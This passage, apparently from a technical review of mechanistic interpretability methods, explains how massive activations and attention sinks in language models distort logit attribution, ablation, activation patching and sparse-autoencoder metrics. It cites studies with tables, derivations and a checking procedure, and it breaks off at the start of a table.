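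*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the Chinchilla language model, uses another correction, subtracting the mean logit over the whole vocabulary, or over the possible answers, to isolate a net effect. This removes what the sink adds equally to all those tokens, but not the differences in what it adds to each. The study also patched the 45 components with the largest direct effects and found that their total effects matched "only somewhat". The top two had much smaller total effects than their direct effects suggested.

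The safest correction is to split each head's score by source token, as in the formula above, and report the sink's part separately. The split is exact once the attention weights and scale are fixed. Janiak and colleagues instead checked whether a head's score depended on the prompt by replacing the head's input with unrelated text. In their four-layer model, the head whose output later heads erase appeared to support "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Its score did not change after the replacement, so the head could not have been using the sentence. The replacement strongly changed the scores of the four other heads they tested on the prompt. They recommend varying the prompts, especially the correct answer, and adding activation patching.

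### A second constant that favours frequent words

Outlier features in the last layer can also add a constant. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates whose typical value across 50,000 text fragments was among the most extreme 1% in the layer. They set those coordinates to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

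| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |

Zeroing as many random coordinates as there were outlier dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Without the outlier dimensions, most models predicted a wider range of tokens. With only those dimensions, they mostly predicted words such as "the" and "in". Macocco and colleagues investigated why by splitting the logits by coordinate instead of by component. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions added about 5 to the logit for "the" even where the model correctly predicted "States", so the other 5,084 coordinates had to outweigh that contribution.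 Five of the eight models they tested worked this way, while in Gemma-2-9B and OPT-13B the outlier dimensions had almost no net effect on the logits.

These coordinates are large for most inputs, so they are not massive activations. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer, but they studied predictions at the end of 100-word contexts, where a first-token spike could not appear. Because of these coordinates, a logit difference between a common word and a rare one includes a preference for common words that is unrelated to the task. In Llama-3-8B, this preference seems to come from the last MLP's weights, so that MLP may score highly on many unrelated prompts. Comparing two candidate words of similar frequency avoids most of the problem.

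### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the final norm and unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. For layer $\ell$, it computes

$$L_\ell(y)=\frac{w_y^\top x_\ell}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_\ell)}.$$

The logit lens uses each layer's own scale, so a massive activation shrinks the rest of the vector rather than producing a logit in the thousands. At a spike token in LLaMA2-7B, the logit for token $y$ is close to $55.1\,w_{y,a}-32.5\,w_{y,b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two affected coordinates. The lens therefore gives nearly the same logits for every text and at every layer of the plateau. A sudden change near layer 2 or layer 31 may look as if the model has formed or dropped a prediction, when an MLP has only added or removed the massive activations.

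If the unembedding gives those coordinates very little weight, the lens has the opposite problem and shows almost nothing of a vector that the model depends on. Cancedda tested this in LLaMA2-13B by removing directions from the output of the fourth layer's MLP. The model's loss stayed high until he restored the darkest 5%, the directions to which the unembedding gives the least weight. He then swapped the removed part of the residual stream between texts instead of deleting it. The first token's vector is the same in every text that begins with a BOS token, so the swap disturbed every position except the first. Restoring the darkest 5% no longer lowered the loss sharply. It did so again when he removed directions only at the first token, which shows that the model depends on the dark directions mainly at that token, the attention sink.

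The model tolerates considerable damage as long as the attention sink is preserved. When Cancedda removed a quarter of the directions after one layer but kept the darkest 5%, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Direct logit attribution can therefore overstate or understate the step-up block's importance. It can give the block a huge score even though a later block cancels its contribution, or a tiny score even though the attention sinks depend on that block.

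### Cosine similarity and rogue dimensions

Researchers often compare activation vectors by cosine similarity, which is also a sum over coordinates:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the average similarity of random token pairs, and called the few that dominate "rogue dimensions". In the final layer of GPT-2 small, three coordinates account for 97% of the average. Without those three, the similarities explain only 23% of the variation in the original ones, so different pairs of tokens would look alike. Yet zeroing the same coordinates in that layer barely changed the model's predictions.

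In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 small, tokens at the first position had an average similarity to each other above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. The two spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B would also have a similarity above 0.99, because their large values are in nearly the same ratio. If an ordinary token's coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, its similarity to the first token would be at most about 0.03, however closely related the two words are.

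Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean over a large text sample and divides by its standard deviation. This brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity in almost every layer of the four transformers they tested. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in GPT-2's final layer, where the rogue dimensions also vary widely.

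In a Llama model, it is better to calculate the means and standard deviations without spike tokens. If a coordinate is 2,557 at one token in every hundred and near zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 254. Standardization would then shrink a difference of 0.5 between two ordinary tokens to 0.002, and the coordinate would contribute almost nothing to the comparison.

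## What do they do to ablation and activation patching?

Sun, Chen and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations to zero, only in the output of layer 2, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, slightly below the roughly 40% expected from guessing. In LLaMA2-13B, the same change raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing an equal number of activations of about median size did no damage.

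Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts did almost no damage. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance depends on these values being present, but not on their varying between inputs. Ablation and activation patching can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, depending on what replaces its output.

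### How general is the collapse?

Owen and colleagues repeated the test on the 17 of their 18 models that have massive activations when the input starts with a BOS token. They used one average for the first position and another for later positions, because the values at the first position are on a different scale. The table gives WikiText perplexity for some of these models on inputs that start with the BOS token.

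| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
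| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their averages is safe in every model. Setting them to zero severely damages some models and barely affects others. The model family doesn't predict which, since Gemma-3-4B breaks down while Gemma-3-12B barely changes. Owen and colleagues found only a weak pattern, in which the damage tends to be worst where the activations jump in the first few layers, stay flat and then drop near the end.

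One possible reason is that the intervention covered only a single layer. In Falcon-2-11B the values rise in several steps, so later layers may produce a new spike after the first is removed. The small effect of this test therefore doesn't prove that a model can work without massive activations. Proving that would require holding the values down at every layer. Ablation can also harm small models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports that zeroing the top six activations in Pythia-160M cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones left it at 40.6%.

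Setting massive activations to their mean is harmless only if the mean is taken over that particular coordinate at that kind of token. Raman and colleagues instead replaced the extreme values in MLP outputs with the mean of the whole tensor, which covers all tokens and coordinates and is presumably close to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 71,200, almost the same as with zeros (71,800).

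### Why one MLP looks essential to every circuit

Suppose a researcher wants to know which components of LLaMA2-7B make a verb agree with its subject, and tests each one by zeroing its output. Zeroing the layer 2 MLP also removes the massive activations it writes at the first token. Later heads lose their attention sink and start adding content from ordinary tokens. The model then fails at agreement, so the researcher adds the MLP to the circuit. The same test would also put the MLP in the circuits for arithmetic, translation and recalling a name, because the model can do none of these without it.

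The finding is true of the model, but it is a false positive for the task because it gives no evidence about how the model handles verbs. No experiment above zeroed the whole MLP and compared circuits across tasks. The closest was by Raman and colleagues, who zeroed only the extreme values in MLP outputs and found that the Llama and Qwen models collapsed on ordinary text. A control task is therefore more useful here than a more precise measurement of the original task. If the ablation does as much damage on unrelated text, the component serves a general function.

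Zero ablation can also make circuits too large. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining good performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The paper suggests that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their normal range. Zeroing the MLP that creates the massive activations would be an extreme example of this.

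### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, both delete what varies across the prompts and keep what is constant. A massive activation is almost entirely constant, so both leave it in place, while zero ablation removes it.

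Zero ablation tests whether the model needs a component's output at all, while mean or resample ablation tests whether the component carries information that differs between prompts. At the first token, the layer 2 MLP in LLaMA2-7B is indispensable under zero ablation but should be nearly irrelevant under mean or resample ablation. Most circuit studies are about information, which is a good reason to prefer mean or resample ablation. Another reason is that zero has no special status, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites to explain why it repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

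*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes two ways that ablation does damage. Deletion removes the information a component carried, and spoofing feeds later components a misleading value. Zeroing a massive activation does almost all of its damage through spoofing, because the activation carried hardly any information.

In mean ablation, the average must be taken separately at each token position. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the MLP writes 2,557 and −1,507 to two coordinates at the first token and zero to those coordinates at all the others. Averaged over all positions, the values are about 25.6 and −15.1. Writing these averages at every position adds a vector of length 30 to tokens whose own length is about 32 (for a typical coordinate of 0.5). Every token, including the first, then carries a weak copy of the spike that makes up almost half of its squared length,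 so the first token no longer stands out.

Comparisons on real circuits show how much the choice matters, though none of them traces the difference to massive activations:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) averaged separately at each position. Its circuits kept an accuracy between 0.14 and 0.68 under mean ablation, but collapsed almost completely under zero ablation in the larger models. Circuits also did slightly better on the kind of input they came from, but this advantage was statistically significant only under resample ablation.
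- In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which studied string-editing operations, zero and mean ablation gave similar results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the individual attention neurons in Mistral-7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros, 49.7% with means and 51.3% with each neuron's most common value. Most of these neurons have values centred on zero, so the three replacements are nearly the same number. The result therefore doesn't show that zero is a harmless replacement for a coordinate that averages 2,557. Accuracy fell further, to between 17.9% and 27.0%, when the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which suggests that a replacement prompt for resampling should resemble the original.

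### Why patching misses a shared first token

Activation patching usually compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one that changes the answer. If copying an activation from one run into the other has no effect, researchers usually conclude that the activation doesn't matter.

That conclusion fails at the start of the prompt. Because of the causal mask, the first token's state after any layer depends on that token alone. If two prompts share their first token, its state is the same in both at every layer, so the patch replaces a vector with itself and has exactly zero effect, however much the model depends on that vector. The same holds at every position before the first difference between the prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call part of a sentence "live" only if some pair of test prompts differs at or before it.

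With a BOS token, both prompts start with the same token, so a Llama model's activations at the first position are identical for both. A map of patching effects will therefore show no effect there in any layer, although zeroing two numbers at that position would wreck the prediction. This result is correct if the map is meant to show where the prompts differ, but a false negative if it is meant to show what the model uses.

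Leaving out the BOS token and starting the prompts with different words does little to make patching the first token informative. Once the massive activations have appeared, normalization makes the two first-token vectors almost identical, so copying one over the other still changes very little. The prompts differ in the queries of later tokens, which determine how much attention goes to the sink. Patching one of those queries, or the head's output at that token, can show whether the head is inactive in one prompt and active in the other.

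### How a moved full stop spoils the alignment

In LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or newline is also a spike token. If every word and full stop is one token, "It rained. Then Mary called" and "It rained then. Mary called" have the same length, but the full stop's spike is at position 3 in the first prompt and position 4 in the second.

Copying the state at position 3, in a middle layer, from the second prompt into the first is meant to transfer the word "then". It also deletes an attention sink, so every later head that used the sink must put that attention elsewhere. Copying position 4 instead leaves the run with an extra sink. Either patch may change the output a good deal, and someone reading a patching map would attribute the change to the word.

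An added full stop does the same and usually shifts all later tokens as well. An abbreviation near the beginning may also be enough, since its full stop can be the first one. In Mixtral and other models with spikes at commas and words such as "of", more kinds of changes can cause the problem.

Mean ablation has a related problem when the first full stop falls at different positions in the reference prompts. The spike at that full stop has values of about 802 and 477. If only one prompt in ten has its first full stop at a given position, the averages at that position are still about 80 and 48. These values account for roughly 90% of the squared length of an ordinary token's vector, and normalization keeps their ratio. Mean ablation could therefore create a sink at a position where most prompts have none. These predictions follow from how the model computes, but there appears to be no published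 test of patching with a moved full stop.

### What the gradient of RMSNorm does to attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. If $M$ is the output measure, $a$ an activation and $\delta$ the change that a patch would make to it, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta.$$

This assumes that the output responds in a straight line. At a spike token, normalization breaks the assumption. Leave out the gains and write RMSNorm as $N(x)=x/s$, with $s=\sqrt{x^\top x/d}$. The derivative of $s$ with respect to $x$ is $x^\top/(ds)$, so the quotient rule gives

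$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial x}=\frac{I}{s}-\frac{x}{s^2}\,\frac{x^\top}{ds}=\frac1s\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d s^2}\right).$$

Because $ds^2$ is the squared length of $x$, the bracket removes the part of a change that lies along $x$ and keeps the rest. The gradient with respect to the spike's size is therefore zero. Any other change is divided by $s$, so a small change at the first token of LLaMA2-7B has about 1/93 of the effect on the next block's input that the same change has at an ordinary token.

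The tiny gradient is correct for small changes, since the blocks are insensitive to them, except for the blocks after the spike's removal, which read whatever is left of the vector at an ordinary scale. The estimate fails when the patch creates or removes a spike, as with the moved full stop. Let $x$ be the full stop's vector, with length 933 and $s=14.6$, and let $y$ be an ordinary vector at right angles to it, with length 32 and $s=0.5$. Normalization gives both a length of 64, so swapping one for the other changes the next block's input by $64\sqrt2\approx 90.5$ in either direction.

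| Patch | True change in the block's input | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spike replaced with ordinary vector | 90.5 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary vector replaced with spike | 90.5 | 1,866 |

The estimate is about 40 times too small in one direction and 20 times too large in the other. Two researchers who start from opposite prompts could reach opposite conclusions about the same position.

Some researchers treat $s$ as a constant during the gradient calculation. According to AtP* (2024), this helps if the two vectors have equal length and usually helps if their cosine similarity is below one half, but it mostly hurts if they are close together. In the example, treating $s$ as a constant reduces the error from 89 to 62 when the spike disappears, which is still about as large as the normalized vector. When the spike appears, the error stays near 1,800.

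There is also evidence that normalization matters less for ordinary prompts than this implies. Earlier papers had suggested that attribution patching would be more accurate without LayerNorm, but its accuracy did not improve significantly in the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models of Baroni and colleagues. Other nonlinear steps must therefore cause most of the error there. This experiment did not test the effect of moving the full stop, because GPT-2 has a spike only at the first token, where both prompts have one.

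### Saturated attention and later corrections

Softmax is one of those other steps. If a head gives the share $p$ of its attention to the sink, the derivative of $p$ with respect to the sink's attention logit is $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1. Take a sink whose logit is 8 higher than those of 100 other tokens, so that $p=0.97$. A patch that lowers the logit by 8 reduces the share to 0.01, but the linear estimate is 0.72. The estimate misses most of the head's shift from the sink to the text. AtP* deals with this saturation by recomputing the softmax for patched queries and keys instead of estimating it linearly. This matters in Llama-class models because many of their heads are nearly saturated on the first token.

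Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that corrections at the patched component cannot be enough, because most of the error comes from the network after it. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the error is

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\Phi(\delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $\Phi$ collects the higher-order terms. One extra backward pass gives the first term. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local figure gave errors above 750%, worse than leaving the estimate alone.

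Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score is

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score far below 1 suggests that the linear estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For large patches, splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The tests replaced random tokens and swapped names.

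When a patch removes or adds a spike, the reliability warning should work better than the second-order correction. Suppose the output measure is the component of the normalized vector along $y$. Replacing the spike $x$ with $y$ raises it by 64. The linear estimate of this change is 2.2, the second-order correction raises the estimate to 4.4, and taking five evenly spaced steps from $x$ to $y$ raises it to about 28. The five steps miss more than half of the change because about 70% of it happens in the last tenth of the path, when the spike has nearly gone. In the other direction, with the component along $x$ as the measure, the correction makes the estimate worse by doubling it from 1,866 to 3,732. The reliability score is 1 in both cases, so it would correctly flag them, and the sensible response is then to run an exact patch.

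Other methods address different parts of the problem. According to Zhang and Wang, Edin and colleagues, who proposed GIM, showed that redistribution inside softmax makes gradient-based methods biased; RelP and EAP-GP change the attribution rule to find more faithful circuits; and Guided-AP learns the systematic errors from a few exact patches. Guided-AP might suit spike tokens, where the error should be similar from prompt to prompt, but this is speculation.

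### Noise, distances and recovery scores

Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to its token embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* warns that this can take a model far outside its normal range and produce noisy results. The noise could also remove a massive activation along with the word information, since a full stop becomes a spike token partly because of the direction of its embedding. In a middle layer, noise with a typical size of 0.5 per coordinate is as large as an ordinary token's vector but only about 1% as large as the first token's. Normalization then makes the noise almost negligible at the first token, so equal noise doesn't test the two positions equally.

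Distances between residual streams can also mislead. Without a BOS token, the largest activation at the first token of LLaMA2-7B varies between texts with a standard deviation of 141. Normalization removes most of this variation, so it hardly affects the model. Yet a difference of 141 adds about 19,900 to a squared distance, compared with about 2,000 for two unrelated ordinary tokens. Comparing outputs instead avoids this problem. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) uses the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the circuit's output and the full model's, and looks at the maximum or a high percentile over many pairs of prompts. If a few pairs have misplaced full stops, they may well be among these highest values even when the average is low.

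Many studies convert the result into a recovery score. With $z$ for the logit difference between the two answers,

$$R=\frac{z_{\text{patched}}-z_{\text{corrupted}}}{z_{\text{clean}}-z_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 0% means that the output matches the corrupted run, and 100% means that it matches the clean run. Suppose $z$ is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. Intervening on a component in a way that destroys the attention sinks may leave the model with no preference between the answers, so $z$ is near 0 and the score is about 50%. The component would then appear to account for half of the behaviour, when in fact the intervention has broken the model. Checking the probability of the two answers, or the perplexity on other text, would reveal this.

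Scores above 100% are also suspect. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction and patches only the part of a state along that direction. They cite a sentiment direction that scored 109.8%, where patching the whole state scored 100%. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they stopped rewarding the method for larger effects.

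### A checking procedure

The following order catches the cheapest mistakes first. Each step notes whether it rests on experiments, on a proof or only on inference.

1. Plot the largest coordinates at every token, in both prompts, with the same BOS setting as in normal use. Experiments on many models support this step, since the positions of spike tokens depend on the model and on the BOS token.
2. Use prompts of equal length with their delimiters in the same places. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying every position of one layer between such prompts gives exactly 100% recovery, which also makes a good test of the code. That a moved delimiter distorts single-position patches is an inference.
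3. Ablate with averages taken separately at each position, or with a closely matched prompt. Tests on 17 models show that averages are safe for the massive activations themselves. For the MLP that writes them, this is an inference.
4. Repeat any large effect on an unrelated task and on ordinary text. The collapse of whole models under zero ablation makes this advisable, but its value for sorting real circuits is inferred.
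5. Treat a zero at any position before the prompts diverge as missing data. This follows from the causal mask and needs no experiment. To find out whether the model depends on a spike there, set its massive activations to zero and then to their means, and compare.
6. Use exact patching wherever only one of the two prompts has a spike, and wherever the reliability score is near 1 or higher. Zhang and Wang tested the score on ordinary patches; its use at spike tokens rests on the algebra above.
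7. Report the raw logit difference next to the recovery score. The example of the broken model is hypothetical, but the check costs nothing.

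## What do they do to sparse autoencoders?

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how much variance it explains, and they find its important features by removing them one at a time. Massive activations make both measurements misleading. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE can explain 99.96% of the variance and still miss a third of the variance outside a single direction. In GPT-2 small, nearly all of the 50 features whose removal does the most damage do not reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random seed. Most of the evidence comes from Delisle and Tan (2026), who trained SAEs on ten models for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

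### The TopK SAE and its loss

An SAE's encoder gives each feature a coefficient, and its decoder adds up the features' directions, weighted by those coefficients. In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ largest coefficients survive. For an activation $x$ with training mean $\mu$, the version that Delisle and Tan used computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-\mu-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x=\mu+b_{\text{dec}}+Dz.$$

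ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each column $d_j$ of $D$ is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training minimizes the mean squared error,

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|x-\hat x\|^2.$$

The loss has no term for the size of the coefficients, so 64 large coefficients cost no more than one small one.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of GPT-2 small, four Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Qwen-2.5-7B, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Each SAE had four times as many features as the stream has coordinates and a budget of $k=64$ active features, and was trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. For most models they trained five SAEs from different seeds. These SAEs are small by current standards. Those in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, were trained on at least four billion tokens each, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

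### How one direction hides the error

The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the total variance $V=\mathbb E\|x-\mu\|^2$. Let $v$ be the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most, and let $w$ be its share of the variance. The error $e=x-\hat x$ splits into a part $e_\parallel$ along $v$ and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up, so

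$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=\frac{\mathbb E\|e_\parallel\|^2+\mathbb E\|e_\perp\|^2}{V}
= w\,\frac{\mathbb E\|e_\parallel\|^2}{wV}+(1-w)\,\frac{\mathbb E\|e_\perp\|^2}{(1-w)V}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the FVU along PC1, and the second is the content FVU, the error on everything else. The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error along it. Dropping that term leaves

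$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, so $1-w$ is 0.00112. The total FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives a content FVU of 0.33. A useless SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would still explain 99.89% of the variance, just 0.11 percentage points less than a perfect one.

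| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
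| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE has the best total FVU of the nine SAEs but the worst content FVU. The Gemma-2-9B SAE has the worst total FVU but ranks in the middle on content FVU.

Massive activations produce such a dominant direction because they put nearly the same huge vector at every spike token. If a small fraction $p$ of tokens have length $M$ in a fixed direction and the rest have a typical length $S$, then

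$$w\approx\frac{pM^2}{pM^2+S^2}.$$

If we counted only the first-token spike in LLaMA2-7B, $w$ would be 99% in texts of 100 tokens but 81% in texts of 2,000. Measurements on a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M show the same trend, with PC1's share falling from 88% in texts of 128 tokens to 67% at 512 and 33% at 2,049. Total FVUs are therefore hard to compare unless they come from texts of the same length.

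### The most important features change with the seed

Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss on ordinary text increased when it ran on the SAE's reconstruction with each feature set to zero. They then looked for each feature in SAEs trained from other seeds, and counted it as shared if some feature there had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

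In GPT-2 small, the most important features were less reproducible than features picked at random, although one would expect them to be the most reproducible because the model itself should determine them. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random. The table gives the percentage of features with a match, and its last two columns relate to two corrections described later.

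| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1-aligned features excluded | Top 50, PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
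| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Llama-3.1-70B, tested with only two seeds, resembles the smaller Llama model, with 38% of the top 50 features and 56% of all features shared. Across the models, the shared fraction of the top 50 falls steeply as PC1 explains more of the variance (a correlation of −0.93).

The features that fail to recur are partly aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan measure alignment as the squared cosine between a feature's direction and PC1. Features below 0.01 recur at the normal rate. Those in a middle range, which starts at 0.01 or 0.03 depending on the model, recur at most 2.6% of the time. Delisle and Tan call these middle-range features tiles, because each run covers PC1 with a different set of them. Every model has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use. Half of the dictionaries have no strongly aligned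 features (0.6 or more). In the other half, these features recur in every run.

The damage is greatest at the top of the ranking, where researchers look when they choose features for a circuit. In GPT-2 small, sharing rises from 5.5% in the top 50 to 46% in the top 150 and 60% in the top 300.

A second GPT-2 experiment, with ten seeds, again gave a rate of 5.5%. Allowing each feature to match only one other feature changed the rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. Replacing features with their mean instead of zero gave 4.0%, and two gradient-based rankings gave 12.5% and 7.0%. The gradient-based rankings also make it less clear that Gemma is unaffected. Ranking features by the coefficient multiplied by its gradient lowered the top-50 rate in Gemma-2-9B from 92% to 16%, well below the rate for its whole dictionary.

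The top-50 rate also depends on how a feature's value is replaced. Delisle and Tan tried resampling the value only where the feature was already active, drawing from its other positive values. The rate was then 83% in GPT-2 small and 96.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, but 52% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. The high rates are probably because a massive activation hardly varies, so resampling barely changes a tile's coefficient and the tile no longer looks important. Resampling every value, including zeros, gave rates as low as zero ablation did in GPT-2 small.

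### Why TopK permits this and an L1 penalty discourages it

Suppose an activation consists of PC1 alone, $x=av$ with $a>0$. A single feature that points along $v$ rebuilds it with a coefficient of $a$. A pair of tilted features does so equally well. Let $u$ be any direction at right angles to $v$, and take

$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u, \qquad \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,d_+ +\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,d_-=av.$$

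The sideways parts cancel, so another run can end up with a different $u$ and both runs will still have zero loss, as long as $k$ is at least 2. With $\cos\theta=0.2$, each feature has an alignment of 0.04 with PC1. If the second run's $u$ is at right angles to the first run's, a feature from one run has a cosine of 0.04 with a feature from the other, far below the 0.7 needed for a match. There are infinitely many such solutions, and TopK does not favor any of them.

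This also explains why tiles look so important. In the example, removing one feature of the pair leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)=6.25a^2$, about six times the $a^2$ left by removing both, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's component perpendicular to PC1. That component accounts for $6a^2$ of the error.

Delisle and Tan checked this in trained SAEs by removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that lies outside PC1. That alone reproduced 97.5% of the loss increase in GPT-2 small, 92% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest figure. A tile's ablation score therefore mostly measures a broken cancellation and reveals little about what the model uses.

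The number of tiles also rises with the budget, $k$. At massive-activation tokens in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features have an alignment of 0.01 or more. In GPT-2 small, halving $k$ to 32 cut the median number of tiles from 65 to 35, but doubling $k$ raised it only to about 71. Doubling the dictionary's size barely changed the median, which was 64.

An L1 penalty adds $\beta\sum_j z_j$ to the loss. The coefficients sum to $a$ for the single aligned feature and to $a/\cos\theta$ for the tilted pair, or $5a$ in the example. In general, the sum is never smaller than the length of $x$, and equals it only when every active feature points along $x$. The penalty therefore favours one solution that every run can find.

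In GPT-2 small, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3 increased top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features fell only from 64 to 63.5, and the content FVU stayed at 0.139. The proof for an isolated signal doesn't fully explain this result, because it predicts a single aligned feature. The number of partly aligned features instead rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. Their recurrence rate rose from 3% to 72%, so the penalty seems to make runs divide PC1 more consistently without stopping them from dividing it.

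Comparing SAE types leads to the same conclusion. For the next table, the researchers ranked only the 1,500 features with the largest average squared activation, so the TopK figure for Llama-3.1-8B is 56% instead of 39.5%.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
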